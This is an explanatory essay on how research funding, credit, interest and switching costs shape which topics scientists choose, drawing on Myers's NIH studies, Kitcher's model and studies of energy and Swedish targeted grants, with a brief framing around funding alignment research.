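# How scientists' choice of research topics responds to funding, and what this implies for alignment research

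## What decides which topic a scientist works on?

Most university scientists choose their own research topics, and funders try to influence the choice with money. Economists distinguish the rate of research (how much people produce) from its direction (which topics they work on). Governments have long tried to steer research towards particular diseases or energy technologies. More recently, funders have begun paying machine learning researchers to take up alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including as the systems grow more capable. How well funding works depends on what else researchers want from a topic and what they lose by leaving their old one.

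### How academic researchers get money

A university usually pays its professors a salary and may buy their first equipment. Researchers apply to outside funders for most other expenses. They choose their own topics in an open competition, while in a targeted call the funder names a topic and considers only proposals on it. A fellowship supports a person, often a student or a recent PhD graduate, for a fixed period.

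The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, runs both open competitions and targeted calls, which it calls requests for applications (RFAs). Each RFA has its own money and its own panel of reviewers, according to an appendix to the economist Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*. Scientists who fail in an open competition can revise the proposal and try again, but those who fail in an RFA can resubmit only to the open competition.

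Competition for this money is stiff. Myers (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, lists the 2020 success rates of seven large funders, from 11 percent at the Wellcome Trust to 33 percent at the German Research Foundation, with the NIH at 21 percent. Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, an interview with Mike Lauer, who oversaw the NIH's outside funding from 2015, gives a lower figure for the NIH, describing how it went from funding 60 percent of applications to funding 10 percent. Myers also surveyed American professors. Those who seek grants expected, on average, to spend about seven hours a week doing so and to bring in around $130,000 a year, compared with the $80,000 a year they were already guaranteed. Only about 3 percent of the professors he invited finished the survey, so these averages are rough. Still, people who depend this much on grants have good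 reason to read a funder's call carefully.

University scientists control most of what they do, so policymakers try to influence their choice of topic by changing the rewards attached to different topics (Myers, 2016, *The Direction of Biomedical Science*). Funders also have reason to leave the choice to scientists. Researchers usually know better than the funder whether a project is feasible, and the funder cannot easily see how they use the money after awarding it (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024, *Designing Scientific Grants*). Paying for results is rarely possible either, because funders can seldom specify in advance what success will look like. Fermat's Last Theorem was an exception. A prize for a proof was offered from 1908, and in 1997 mathematicians could agree that Andrew Wiles had earned it.

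Open competitions draw more on what researchers know about feasibility than targeted calls do, but they also bring in more proposals that suit the researcher better than the funder. Many scientists accept lower pay in return for the freedom to choose their topics, so funders who took that freedom away would probably have to pay them more.

### Credit for being first

Scientists work for recognition as well as money, and recognition goes mainly to whoever makes a discovery first. The sociologist Robert Merton described this priority system in 1957. According to Carnehl and colleagues, Hill and Stein found that structural biologists who narrowly lost a race to a discovery suffered a large penalty but kept some of the credit.

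In 1994 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained why this system may lead scientists to the wrong topics. The public wants a problem solved and has no stake in who solves it or whether the answer comes two months sooner, but both matter enormously to the scientist. In an example from Myers, curing either of two diseases would certainly win a Nobel Prize, but one is much easier to cure. Scientists will choose the easier one, even if curing the harder one would do far more good.

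Crowding has a similar cause. Each extra researcher on a popular problem may speed up the discovery by less than the one before, but newcomers consider their own chance of making it first, not how little they add. Competition can also make the work worse. Hill and Stein found that the most promising projects in structural biology attracted more competition, finished sooner and were of lower quality.

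Credit can also lead researchers to choose different approaches, as the philosopher Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can build models and guess. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so chemists who care only about finding the truth all choose it. If it doesn't work, they never find the answer. Now suppose the chemists want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. A chemist's odds are then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Once enough chemists are using crystallography, some of them would have better odds building models.

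In one version of the argument, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the upper limit on its chance of success and k measures how quickly the chance approaches that limit as people join. Suppose there are thirty chemists, p is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, k is 0.5 for both, and at most one of the methods can work. The truth-seekers all use crystallography and have a 60 percent chance of success. The prize-seekers settle at twenty on crystallography and ten on model-building, in proportion to the two values of p, and have an almost 90 percent chance. The best split is sixteen and fourteen, which improves on that by a fraction of a percentage point.

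The result is worse if a method needs a critical mass of people before it makes much progress. Then a lone chemist who gives up crystallography gains nothing, and a large community can stay stuck on the favoured method. Kitcher's remedy was for several people to switch together, as happens when the head of a laboratory changes method and the graduate students have to follow. A targeted funding call might help in the same way, because it offers money to many people at once.

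Michael Strevens took the defence of credit further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), arguing that rewarding only the first discoverer is an especially good way to divide resources among research programmes for society's benefit. But Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg argue that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes these models behave quite differently, according to a summary of their project, *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Kitcher's model, for example, assumes that chemists know each method's odds of success and how many colleagues are using it. Real chemists have a rough idea at best, and Kitcher admitted that he was idealising.

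The models also leave out much that a funder would want to know. Bedessem (2018) notes the complaint that they ignore how science funding works. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions help decide who works on what, and that moving scientists from one method to another is hard in practice. Credit also doesn't always follow the rule, because news of a discovery spreads unevenly through a community. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that this can disadvantage researchers from marginalised groups. So credit gives scientists some reason to avoid crowded topics, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work on the topics where society needs them.

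The problem gets worse when a topic's value lies in the future. Myers's lecture slides *The Economics of Science* (2024) present a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which a researcher divides effort between a technology that sells now and an alternative that may sell later. Work on the alternative pays the researcher only if demand shifts to it and no rival has overtaken the work by then. If demand does shift, society benefits from the work even if a rival has overtaken it, because the rival will have built on it. Researchers therefore put too little effort into the alternative, and the shortfall grows with competition. The difficulty of changing fields is one thing that counteracts this, because people stuck in an unfashionable field keep it going, and everyone benefits if the field later turns out to matter.

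### A simple model of the choice

These motives fit into one sum, which a researcher can work out for each topic:

value of a topic = (chance of winning a grant × size of the grant) + expected credit + personal interest − switching cost

The researcher picks the topic with the highest total. Credit and interest are nonpecuniary (non-monetary) motives, as are freedom and devotion to a cause. The switching cost is everything a researcher spends or gives up to change topic, including skills, equipment and reputation. (It can also include lost interest, but here interest is counted separately.) Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment in biomedicine often costs more than $100,000.

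The switching cost grows with the distance between the new topic and the researcher's past work. Economists measure that distance with scientific similarity, a score computed from the text of papers, grant proposals and funding calls. In Myers's version, two documents score as similar when both often use the same terms and those terms are rare elsewhere.

A hypothetical virologist who has spent ten years on influenza sees a targeted funding call on drug-resistant bacteria. The virologist has a 20 percent chance of winning a $1 million influenza grant in the open competition and a 30 percent chance of winning a grant under the call. All figures in this example are invented. Those for credit, interest and switching costs measure each by how much expected grant money the virologist would trade for it.

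| Thousands of dollars | Influenza, $1m grant | Bacteria, $1m grant | Bacteria, $1.5m grant | Bacteria, $2m grant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected grant money | 200 | 300 | 450 | 600 |
| Expected credit | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Personal interest | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Switching cost | 0 | −250 | −250 | −250 |
| Total | 400 | 190 | 340 | 490 |

At $1 million, the call offers more expected money than influenza does, but the virologist still ignores it and would switch only if the grant passed $1.7 million. The extra money that makes someone indifferent between a less attractive option and a more attractive one is called a compensating differential. Starting from the $1 million call, the differential is $210,000 of expected money, which at 30 percent odds means adding $700,000 to the grant.

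A colleague who already does some work on bacteria might face a switching cost of only $50,000. The $1 million call is worth $390,000 to them, slightly less than influenza, so a grant of $1.1 million is enough to make them switch. A modest rise in funding therefore attracts only the scientists who were already close to switching.

A bigger grant may also attract more rivals. If doubling the grant to $2 million cuts the virologist's odds from 30 to 20 percent, the total falls to $290,000 and influenza is again the better choice. The virologist could also avoid the whole switching cost by relabelling, which means describing the existing influenza work in the call's terms and hoping that the reviewers accept it.

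The elasticity of direction measures how far researchers shift topic in response to funding. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) defines it as the percentage change in scientific similarity that comes with a one percent change in expected funding. If the elasticity is 0.1, 10 percent more money changes similarity by 1 percent. Myers found that at the NIH, even small changes of topic take a lot of money.

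A funding call can increase research on a topic in two ways. If the virologist takes up bacteria because of the $2 million, that is a treatment effect, a change in what a given researcher does. If the call instead pays for a bacteriologist who would otherwise have left research, that is a selection effect, a change in who works on the topic. A funder who just wants more research on bacteria may be happy with either, but a call that only bacteriologists answered is no evidence that money can persuade virologists to change topic.

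### Why cause is hard to establish

If the number of papers on a topic doubles after a funder announces a call, the call may be the reason. But funders do not choose topics at random, and the events that lead them to a topic can also draw scientists to it. Myers recounts that after the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress requested Zika research in the NIH's appropriations bill, and a request for applications on countermeasures against a range of pathogens included a Zika vaccine. The outbreak also brought attention and urgency to the topic, so many virologists might have moved to it without the call.

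The virologist in the table shows how misleading this can be. Suppose an outbreak of resistant bacteria raises the expected credit from $80,000 to $200,000 and the personal interest from $60,000 to $160,000. The topic is now worth $410,000 even with the old $1 million grant, so the virologist switches. If the funder raised the grant to $1.5 million in the same month, an observer would probably attribute the switch to the extra money, even though the larger grant would not have caused it without the outbreak.

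The error can also go in the other direction. NIH staff told Myers that they use RFAs to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Thomas Insel, as director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said that his institute used them to open up neglected fields and to support risky science that might do badly in ordinary review. Scientists may have been avoiding such topics for good reasons. An RFA that only just offsets those reasons will look like a failure, though it may have moved many people. Lobbying pulls Congress towards diseases with a heavy burden and good scientific prospects, so the two errors may partly cancel out. Myers found that RFAs did not appear to target "hot" topics. This is reassuring about the NIH in the years he studied, but a funder who rushes money to a fashionable subject cannot assume the same.

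Very large programmes are also hard to evaluate, because there may be nothing to compare them with. President Obama's BRAIN Initiative involved six federal agencies and more than twenty other organisations, and its long-term aims ranged from Alzheimer's disease to traumatic brain injury. Myers observes that it is unclear which fields the initiative affected, let alone how they would have developed without it.

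Comparing grant winners with losers helps with some of this, since both groups wanted to work on the topic. But Myers notes from earlier studies of funding agencies that applicants tend to publish on the ideas they proposed whether or not they win. Some would have done the work without the call for proposals. Others may have become interested while writing the proposal, in which case the call changed their direction even if they won no money, and comparing winners with losers will miss that effect.

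## How much money does it take to move a scientist to a new topic?

At the NIH, it takes roughly four times the usual grant money to move a scientist a short way from their past work. Myers estimated this by studying which scientists answered the agency's targeted funding calls, how far each call was from their earlier research, and how much money it offered. The move is about as big as switching from a vaccine against one virus to a vaccine against another, tested in the same species of monkey.

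### The calls and the scientists

Myers used NIH grant data from 2002 to 2009, according to a summary by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. A grant won through a targeted call typically lasted four years and paid $2 million to $3 million.

Myers included only calls that had their own money. This excluded the NIH's "program announcements", which ask for work on a topic but mostly reserve no funds for it. The agency still makes such requests. *Advancing “Science of Science” Research* (2026), for example, describes a topic the NIH wants studied and tells scientists to apply through its general competitions. Myers's results can't show whether requests like this lead scientists to change topics.

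To study who applies, Myers formed 20.2 million pairs of scientists and funding calls. The scientist applied in about 11,000 of these pairs, or about one in 1,800. A low rate is expected because most calls have nothing to do with a given scientist's work.

### Measuring the distance to a call

For each pair, Myers compared the call's stated objectives with the abstracts of the scientist's papers. He used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine runs to find related articles. Lin and Wilbur, who published it in 2007, wanted to estimate how likely it is that someone interested in one document will be interested in another. The algorithm gives every topic in a document a weight:

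weight = λ × √(1/f)

Here f is how common the topic is across all documents, and λ is larger the more often the topic comes up in this document. To score two documents, the algorithm multiplies each topic's weight in one by its weight in the other and adds the products.

Suppose one abstract in 100 mentions vaccines, one in 10,000 mentions dengue, and λ is 1 throughout. If a call and a paper both mention vaccines, that adds 100 to their score, while a shared mention of dengue adds 10,000. Lin and Wilbur tuned λ until the scores agreed with people's judgements of similarity.

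Most scientists have many papers, so Myers had to reduce each scientist's scores to one. He tried the score of the closest paper, the average score and the median, and he tried using only papers from the last five years. He also had to account for applicants not proposing exactly what a call describes. For people who applied, he could compare the proposal with their past papers. He used the pattern among them to predict how far everyone else would have had to move.

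Proposals show which topics scientists were willing to move to, whether or not the work succeeded. Azoulay and colleagues had used the same algorithm on publications to show that researchers from neighbouring fields move in after a scientist in a field dies prematurely, but they could see only the moves that led to a published paper.

Myers measures distance in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the scores typically vary from one application to another. To show what one standard deviation means, he takes a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys and asks what it might do next:

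| Position among NIH applications | Next project |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation closer than average | A dengue vaccine trial in rhesus monkeys |
| Average | A DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (a relative of HIV) in rhesus monkeys |
| One standard deviation further than average | A new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses |

Similarly, if an economist has just written about whether large drug companies are better at discovering drugs, the average next project is about experience and alliances in drug development. A project one standard deviation further away is about how Medicare affects drug companies' research. Even the "distant" projects are ones that a colleague in the same department might be doing.

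### Pricing a move by comparing payoffs

Myers put a price on these distances in two ways. One compared the money scientists could expect to win from targeted calls with what they could expect to win from the open competition.

If scientists could change topics at no cost, they would apply to any call that paid better than the open competition until the added competition removed the advantage. Myers argues that if calls keep paying better, it is because of the cost of switching topics. When few scientists already work near a call's topic, others apply only until the extra money equals their cost of switching, so the remaining difference in pay measures that cost.

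In an invented example, an applicant can expect $100,000 from the open competition and $120,000 from a call. Applicants to the call propose work 0.1 standard deviations further from their past papers, so moving a scientist that far costs an extra $20,000. If the cost is proportional to distance, moving a scientist a full standard deviation costs $200,000.

In the real data, scientists who answered calls proposed work further from their past papers. They were also more likely to win, and they won larger grants. Myers compared each call with open applications to the same NIH institute, in the same broad area of science and the same year, and found that first-year awards were about 9 percent larger under calls. This might only be because better scientists answer calls, so he also compared grants won by the same person, and the gap grew to 22 percent. That comparison included only 529 scientists.

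The whole premium was much bigger, about 65 percent according to ACSH, which took the figure from the 2018 draft of the paper. If that figure covers both the size of the grant and the chance of winning it, the chance must have been a third to a half higher for call applications than for open ones. This advantage depends on comparing applications within the same area of science. In a separate sample that Myers used to study what grants produce, 47 percent of call applications won and 50 percent of open ones did, before any adjustment for field or year.

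The method also assumes that scientists neither like nor dislike calls in themselves. If they like calls, perhaps because they learn from them what the agency wants, they will accept a smaller premium, and the method will underestimate the cost of moving. If they dislike calls, part of the premium compensates them for that, and the method will overestimate the cost.

Whatever the exact premium, the funder pays it to everyone who wins funding. A scientist who is only just persuaded to switch topics roughly breaks even, while one who was already working on the topic gets the same terms for changing very little. Economists call the second scientist's surplus a rent, and Myers lists it among the effects of targeted funding. A funder who raises the premium to attract scientists from other topics therefore also pays more to those already working on this one.

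### Pricing a move by who applies

The payoff comparison uses only people who applied for something. Myers's other method also learns from the people who saw a call and left it alone. He models the chance that a scientist applies as

chance of applying = a + σ × similarity + ϕ × purse + δ × expected rivals

where the purse is all the money set aside for the call. The model also allows for some scientists applying more often than others, and for differences between years and between NIH institutes.

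The price of a move follows from σ and ϕ. If a call is one unit less similar to a scientist's work, the chance of applying falls by σ. One more unit of money raises it by ϕ. So it takes σ/ϕ units of money to make up for one unit of similarity. Expressed in percentages, the same trade gives the elasticity of direction:

elasticity = (ϕ × purse) / (σ × similarity)

Competition makes the effect of money harder to estimate. A large purse attracts more rivals, so a model that ignored them would underestimate how strongly money attracts scientists. But Myers could not simply add the number of applicants to the model. If a call had some attraction missing from the data, such as an unusually helpful official, more people would apply, and the estimates would wrongly imply that scientists like having rivals.

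What matters to a scientist deciding whether to apply is how many rivals to expect. Myers estimated this with a procedure that Bajari and colleagues had published in 2010:

1. Estimate each scientist's chance of applying from the purse, the similarity and the call's other features, leaving rivals out.
2. Use the result to predict a chance of applying for every scientist and every call.
3. For each scientist, add up everyone else's predicted chances. The total is the number of rivals that scientist should expect.
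4. Estimate the chance of applying again, this time with the expected rivals included.

This works only if how close another scientist's work is to a call affects my decision solely by making them more likely to compete with me. It would fail if, say, people who work near a call also encourage their friends to apply. Myers asked some past applicants about this and found no sign that it mattered.

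Including rivals increased the effect of money by 73 percent in one version of the model and by 77 to 91 percent in the others.

### What the estimates came to

The published appendix reports several versions of the entry model, which differ in how they measure similarity. The table shows how many more applications Myers found per 10,000 pairs when similarity or money rose by one standard deviation, with expected rivals held fixed. On average, there were 5.5 applications per 10,000 pairs.

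| Papers used to score similarity | Effect of similarity | Effect of money | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Closest paper, last five years | 17.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Median of all papers | 15.1 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Average of all papers | 20.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Closest of all papers | 23.5 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Similarity mattered three to six times as much as money in every version, and it mattered most for the scientists nearest to a call. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) includes a chart from the article showing that being in the top 1 percent for similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Even a scientist who is closer to a call than four-fifths of colleagues almost certainly won't apply.

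In the abstract of his 2018 draft, Myers wrote that a move of one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract of the 2020 article gives neither figure, only "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". But the fourfold increase is still in the article's appendix, and in a 2024 lecture Myers put the elasticity at about 0.1.

These figures are compatible. If an extra $1 million a year makes a grant four times as large, the grant started at about $330,000 a year. That is plausible, because first-year awards in the appendix average $400,000 including the university's overheads, which Myers's main figures leave out. The elasticity of 0.1 also fits, because a fourfold increase is a rise of 300 percent, which would change similarity by 30 percent. ACSH describes the move that costs $1 million a year as one to a field "30% less" similar,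 such as switching to a different virus while keeping the research animal and the approach.

The 65 percent premium is probably much lower than the 300 percent figure because it covers a much shorter move. It is the extra money that calls paid for their applicants to move further than open applicants did. If moving a full standard deviation costs an extra 300 percent and the cost rises in proportion to distance, a 65 percent premium pays for a move of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

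Myers's conclusion about value for money changed more between the draft and the article. In the 2018 draft, Myers judged the costs and benefits of targeted and open research "quite similar". In the 2020 article, Myers thought the extra cost of targeted research might be more than offset because more productive scientists were applying for it.

ACSH also reports from the draft that scientists treated one more competitor as equivalent to losing about $80,000 of award. That is close to what the difference in odds alone would justify. In the sample Myers used to study productivity, the average call application was one of about 25 competing for nine grants, and it asked for $1.9 million. A 26th applicant would lower everyone's chances, and the grant would have to grow by 4 percent, or about $75,000, to make up for it. So scientists seem to take competition into account sensibly, at least if the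 $80,000 refers to the whole grant. Their weak response to money is therefore unlikely to come from failing to calculate the expected payoff.

### A worked example

One example is a call for a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, with 25 expected applicants and nine grants that each pay $400,000 in the first year and $1.9 million in total. A scientist whose work is at an average distance from the call has a 5.5 in 10,000 chance of applying. Being one standard deviation closer adds 17.5 in 10,000 in the version of the model that uses the closest paper from the last five years, which brings the chance to 23 in 10,000.

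By Myers's estimate, the expected award would have to quadruple to make the first scientist as likely to apply as the second. At the current odds of nine in 25, the expected first-year award is $144,000, so it would have to rise to $576,000. If the odds stayed the same, each grant would have to pay $1.6 million in the first year and $7.6 million overall, and the cost of the whole call would rise from $17 million to $68 million.

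Even then, the first scientist will almost certainly not apply. The funder has raised the chance of an application from about one in 1,800 to about one in 435.

Four times the money would be enough to attract one scientist only if no one else responded to it. In practice, the extra money makes every other scientist more likely to apply, which lowers each applicant's chance of winning. For scientists at an average distance, the model implies that four times the money brings about four times the applicants. If the funder spent the increase on larger grants and applications rose from 25 to 100, each applicant's expected award would be the same as before the increase.

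A funder who announces a larger purse to everyone should probably look at the version of the model that leaves out rivals. That version gives money less weight, which Myers treats as a bias. It is a bias if the aim is to learn how much a scientist values money, but the lower weight also reflects the additional rivals that a larger purse attracts. In this version, one standard deviation of similarity is worth 6.8 standard deviations of money instead of 4.3, and on the same scale the price of the move rises from four times the original money to nearly six.

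The call needs only about 25 applicants. Scientists who are one standard deviation closer to the topic than average apply at a rate of 23 in 10,000, so a pool of about 11,000 of them would be enough. The pool could be far smaller if it contained people from the top 1 percent. Filling a call is cheap when enough people already work nearby. The high price applies when too few do, or when the funder specifically wants people from elsewhere.

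### How far to trust the price

The evidence on similarity is stronger than the evidence on money. A single call is close to some scientists' work and far from others', so Myers could compare different people facing the same offer. But each call offers only one amount of money, so he had to compare different calls to estimate the effect of money. The NIH may offer more for subjects that scientists were already avoiding or already keen on, which would bias that estimate.

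The entry model also makes the doubtful assumption that every scientist sees every call. A cancer biologist is more likely to hear about a cancer call than a malaria call, if only from colleagues. Some of the people who ignored distant calls may never have read them, and their failure to apply would appear in the model as a high switching cost. More money would do little to reach them, but an email might. Myers's price is therefore best read as the cost of getting a distant scientist to respond to the calls as the NIH ran them, which could be much higher than the cost of switching topics.

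The premium received by scientists who answered a call is probably too small to move a typical scientist, because anyone who needed more stayed out. The payoff comparison includes only applicants. Myers counts roughly 140,000 scientists who could have entered, of whom about 16,000 apply to the NIH in a given year. The average also hides any differences within the group, such as between a new researcher and one with a laboratory full of specialised equipment.

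The similarity scores compare words, so they can misjudge how similar two pieces of work are. The software Myers used in another part of the study to assign medical subject headings has the same weakness. When he ran his own abstract through it, it labelled the paper "Elasticity", a heading that refers to materials springing back into shape. Two laboratories that use identical methods on different diseases may share few rare terms, so an easy move between them would look like a long one. Laboratories that study the same virus, one with monkeys and the other with equations, may look closer than they are.

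NIH calls make this worse because they usually cover more than one topic. A Zika specialist was a perfect fit for one item in the call on countermeasures against pathogens but matched the full text poorly, so the score would have exaggerated the distance. Relabelling causes the opposite error in the payoff comparison. Applicants who relabel their work seem to have moved further than they have, so moving seems to take less money than it does.

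All these problems affect the price of a short move, but the price of a long one is close to guesswork. The entry model is linear, so each standard deviation costs the same, and moving two would take seven times the original money. If the elasticity instead stayed at 0.1, each further 1 percent reduction in similarity would raise the required grant by another 10 percent. Even the 30 percent move would then take 35 times the original money, and a 60 percent move would take more than 9,000 times. We can't tell from Myers's data which assumption is closer to the truth, because hardly any of the scientists made a long move.

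The straight line must be wrong somewhere, because it gives a scientist one standard deviation further from a call than average a minus 12 in 10,000 chance of applying. The chart with the hundredfold difference suggests that the real curve shows almost no response across most of the range, then rises steeply among the closest scientists. If so, offsetting a small difference in distance among those scientists may take far more money than the average price, while further out there may be no realistic sum that attracts many applicants.

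Long moves could also cost less than short ones relative to the distance covered, because much of the cost of changing topic is fixed. A scientist who needs a new instrument has to pay for it whether the new topic is fairly far from the old one or very far, and the same may be true of hiring someone who knows how to use it.

Myers warns that his results apply only to calls on the scale the NIH used in those years. Each call was small compared with the open competition, to which scientists could always return. A programme large enough to bring new journals, jobs and colleagues to a topic would change the credit a scientist could expect from working on it, as well as the money. Like Kitcher's chemists, scientists who turn down a large grant today might accept a smaller one once enough others had moved.

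## Do targeted grants produce new work or only new labels?

Targeted grants probably lead to some new work. American energy researchers who won grants moved closer to the grant's topic than similar researchers who didn't. It is much less clear how much of this shift was relabelling. Myers's estimate of the price of moving a scientist to a different topic can't settle this, because it is based on applications, and scientists may not go on to study what they propose.

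### Energy researchers who won grants

*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) tracks the publications of scientists who won grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to see whether they changed direction. It compares the winners with matched controls, scientists who had resembled them before the grants, and uses text analysis to measure how close each person's papers were to the topic of the grant.

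After the award, the winners' research moved closer to the grant topic than the matched scientists' research did. The effect was largest for the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), an Energy Department agency that explicitly tries to bring new scientists into clean energy. General calls, such as those from the NSF's traditional directorates (its divisions for broad areas of science), had a smaller effect.

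ARPA-E funds projects that have a high risk of failure but would bring large benefits if they succeeded (Lowry, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*). By law, its job is to overcome long-term and high-risk barriers to new energy technology, according to a 2017 assessment by the National Academies. That gives it more reason than most funders to back someone with an unusual idea and no record in the field.

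The US energy research agency ARPA-E announces calls on specific topics throughout the year. Every three years it also runs an open call, in which researchers can propose any topic within its mission, according to the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. A specific call can help outsiders by telling them what problem the agency wants solved. A chemist who makes membranes for water filters may never have thought of applying for energy money, but might recognise the problem in a call for better battery membranes.

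ARPA-E also makes awards to early-career scientists. Stockton-Juárez reports in *2025 IGNIITE Awards Spotlight Young Scientists Doing High-Risk, High-Reward Energy Research* that the 2025 winners worked on subjects ranging from fusion to using AI to improve energy storage. But ARPA-E funds insiders too. One project from its open call, which improved a way of making solar cells, came from a scientist who already worked at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL).

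ARPA-E's lead over the NSF may be due to its winners starting further from the topics it funds, rather than its grants being better at redirecting research. For example, if similarity to a clean energy topic were scored from 0 to 100, an outsider might go from 20 to 50 after an ARPA-E grant, and an insider from 60 to 65 after an NSF grant. The outsider would have moved six times as far, though the insider's work would still be closer to the topic.

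The applicants' freedom to choose a topic also affects the comparison. In a general call, scientists mostly propose work close to what they already do, so they can carry out the whole project and barely change topic. A small shift after an NSF grant is therefore not evidence that the winners relabelled existing work, since they may have done exactly what they proposed.

When a researcher moves into clean energy, another field can also lose that person's work. The Sloan Foundation, which paid for the energy study, wanted to know whether funding draws established researchers away from other subjects or brings in young researchers who don't yet have an agenda. Society gains less from a good battery researcher if that person gave up good work on cancer. Measuring how much less would require tracking the topics that grant winners left.

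### The effect of applying

Some winners would have taken up the topic without the money, and some rejected applicants might take it up anyway. Rejected applicants are therefore a useful third group, alongside winners and scientists who never applied.

Mancuso and Broström studied all three groups in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2023), using 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. For each call, they found scientists in the same fields who could have applied but didn't. They then measured how similar everyone's publications were to the text of the call.

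Each comparison captures something different:

| Groups compared | Possible reasons for a difference |
|---|---|
| Rejected applicants and non-applicants | Interest in the topic; the work of applying |
| Winners and non-applicants | Interest in the topic; the work of applying; the grant; the reviewers' choice of winners |
| Winners and rejected applicants | The grant; the reviewers' choice of winners |

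In the 2023 draft of Mancuso and Broström's 2026 *Research Policy* article, applicants shifted their research towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did. But the data didn't show winners shifting faster than rejected applicants. Differences in how much people published after the call didn't explain this. The lack of movement was most striking among male winners and junior winners.

Winners may have relabelled their existing work in the foundation's terms and carried on with it. That would make it hard to explain why rejected applicants kept pace with them, since rejected applicants had no grant to justify.

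Another explanation is that writing a proposal drew the rejected applicants to the topic too. It may have given them ideas and new collaborators, which they could take to another funder or use in a cheaper version of the project. Mancuso and Broström cite a study by Ayoubi and colleagues of 775 applicants to a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary research. Whether or not they won a grant, those applicants published more than comparable scientists who hadn't applied, and drew on a broader range of knowledge.

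The reviewers may also have contributed by choosing applicants whose work was already closest to the call, which would have left the winners less room to move toward it than the losers. A grant might also have kept a winner from drifting away from the topic, and this would count as no movement.

A researcher who had compared the Swedish winners only with non-applicants would have seen a clear shift towards the call's topic and might well have credited the grants. The American energy study could have the same problem. It compares winners with scientists who had similar publication records, but people who apply for a clean energy grant are probably more interested in clean energy than other scientists with such records, and might have moved towards it without the grant.

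The winners of NIH calls seem to have done something close to what they proposed, at least to begin with. Mancuso and Broström note that, in Myers's data, these scientists first published papers very similar to the call's objectives. So most of them probably didn't take the money and ignore the call. But they may already have been planning those papers, or they may have described their usual work in the call's vocabulary.

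### Counting newcomers to Alzheimer's research

Funders often judge a programme by how many new people it attracts, which is much easier than finding a comparison group. The National Institute on Aging, which leads the NIH's research on Alzheimer's disease, increased its funding for that research from 2015 to 2018. Counting the newcomers would be an obvious way to judge the increase.

Neither the number of newcomers nor their share of awards can show how many came because of the extra money. In an invented example, a funder expands a programme from 400 awards to 800, each to a different person, and 40 percent of the awardees, or 320, are new to the field. If 40 percent would also have been new without the expansion, it doubled the number of newcomers from 160 to 320 without making the field any more attractive to outsiders. If only 20 percent would have been new, it quadrupled the number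 from 80 to 320.

The count also depends on how the funder defines a newcomer. A scientist who has studied brain inflammation for ten years may never have held an Alzheimer's grant but may already know much of the relevant biology. This scientist could become a newcomer to Alzheimer's research by changing the introduction to a proposal, and would add as much to a count of awardees as someone who spent two years learning to work with dementia patients.

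The institute also offered supplements to existing grants, so a scientist funded to study another disease could get extra money to add work on Alzheimer's. Supplements make it easier to take up the new topic because the scientist keeps the old project, along with its staff and equipment. For example, a team following heart patients could start testing the patients' memory. That would produce new data on dementia even if everyone on the team still saw themselves as heart researchers.

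But supplements also make relabelling easy. If the team had already planned to test the patients' memory, the extra money would pay for nothing new. A count of teams new to Alzheimer's research would still include this team, but comparing its original study plan with the tests it carried out would reveal the relabelling.

For the expansion as a whole, the institute could have compared applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly lost, or counted newcomers to research on a similar disease, such as Parkinson's, in the same years. Either comparison would have given a better idea of the expansion's effect than the number of newcomers alone, although some of the losing applicants would have entered the field anyway, and money for Alzheimer's might have drawn people away from Parkinson's.

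### Why scientists relabel

Relabelling existing work spares scientists most of the effort of changing topics, and many know their funders well enough to try it. Serrano Velarde (2018) describes evidence that researchers in competitive systems adapt their agendas to fit funding programmes, and cites Laudel (2006), among others, on how skilled they are at dealing with funders.

Laudel interviewed scientists about how they adapt to their funding. A later chapter, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel 2023), sorts the responses into four kinds. Scientists can try to change the funding environment, find ways to win money, find ways to use it, or adapt the content of their research. Only the last necessarily involves studying something different. A scientist who tells an interviewer that they "responded to the funder's priorities" could mean any of the four.

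In *Governing Science* (2016), the most thorough review of the subject, Gläser and Laudel conclude that "window dressing" plays an important part in winning grants, but they have little doubt that targeted funding also increases research on the intended topics. They could not say how much of each there is, because few studies had examined how funding affects the content of research, and most of those relied on scientists' own accounts.

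Those accounts have weaknesses. Scientists may not want to admit that they relabelled old work to please a funder. They may also overstate how much a funder's priorities constrained them, especially if they resent the funder. Even an honest scientist may not know whether they would have changed topic anyway. Gläser and Laudel suggest checking interviews against each scientist's publications, but they point out that it would still be hard to connect a change in one laboratory to a policy, or to tell whether many such changes amount to a shift across the field.

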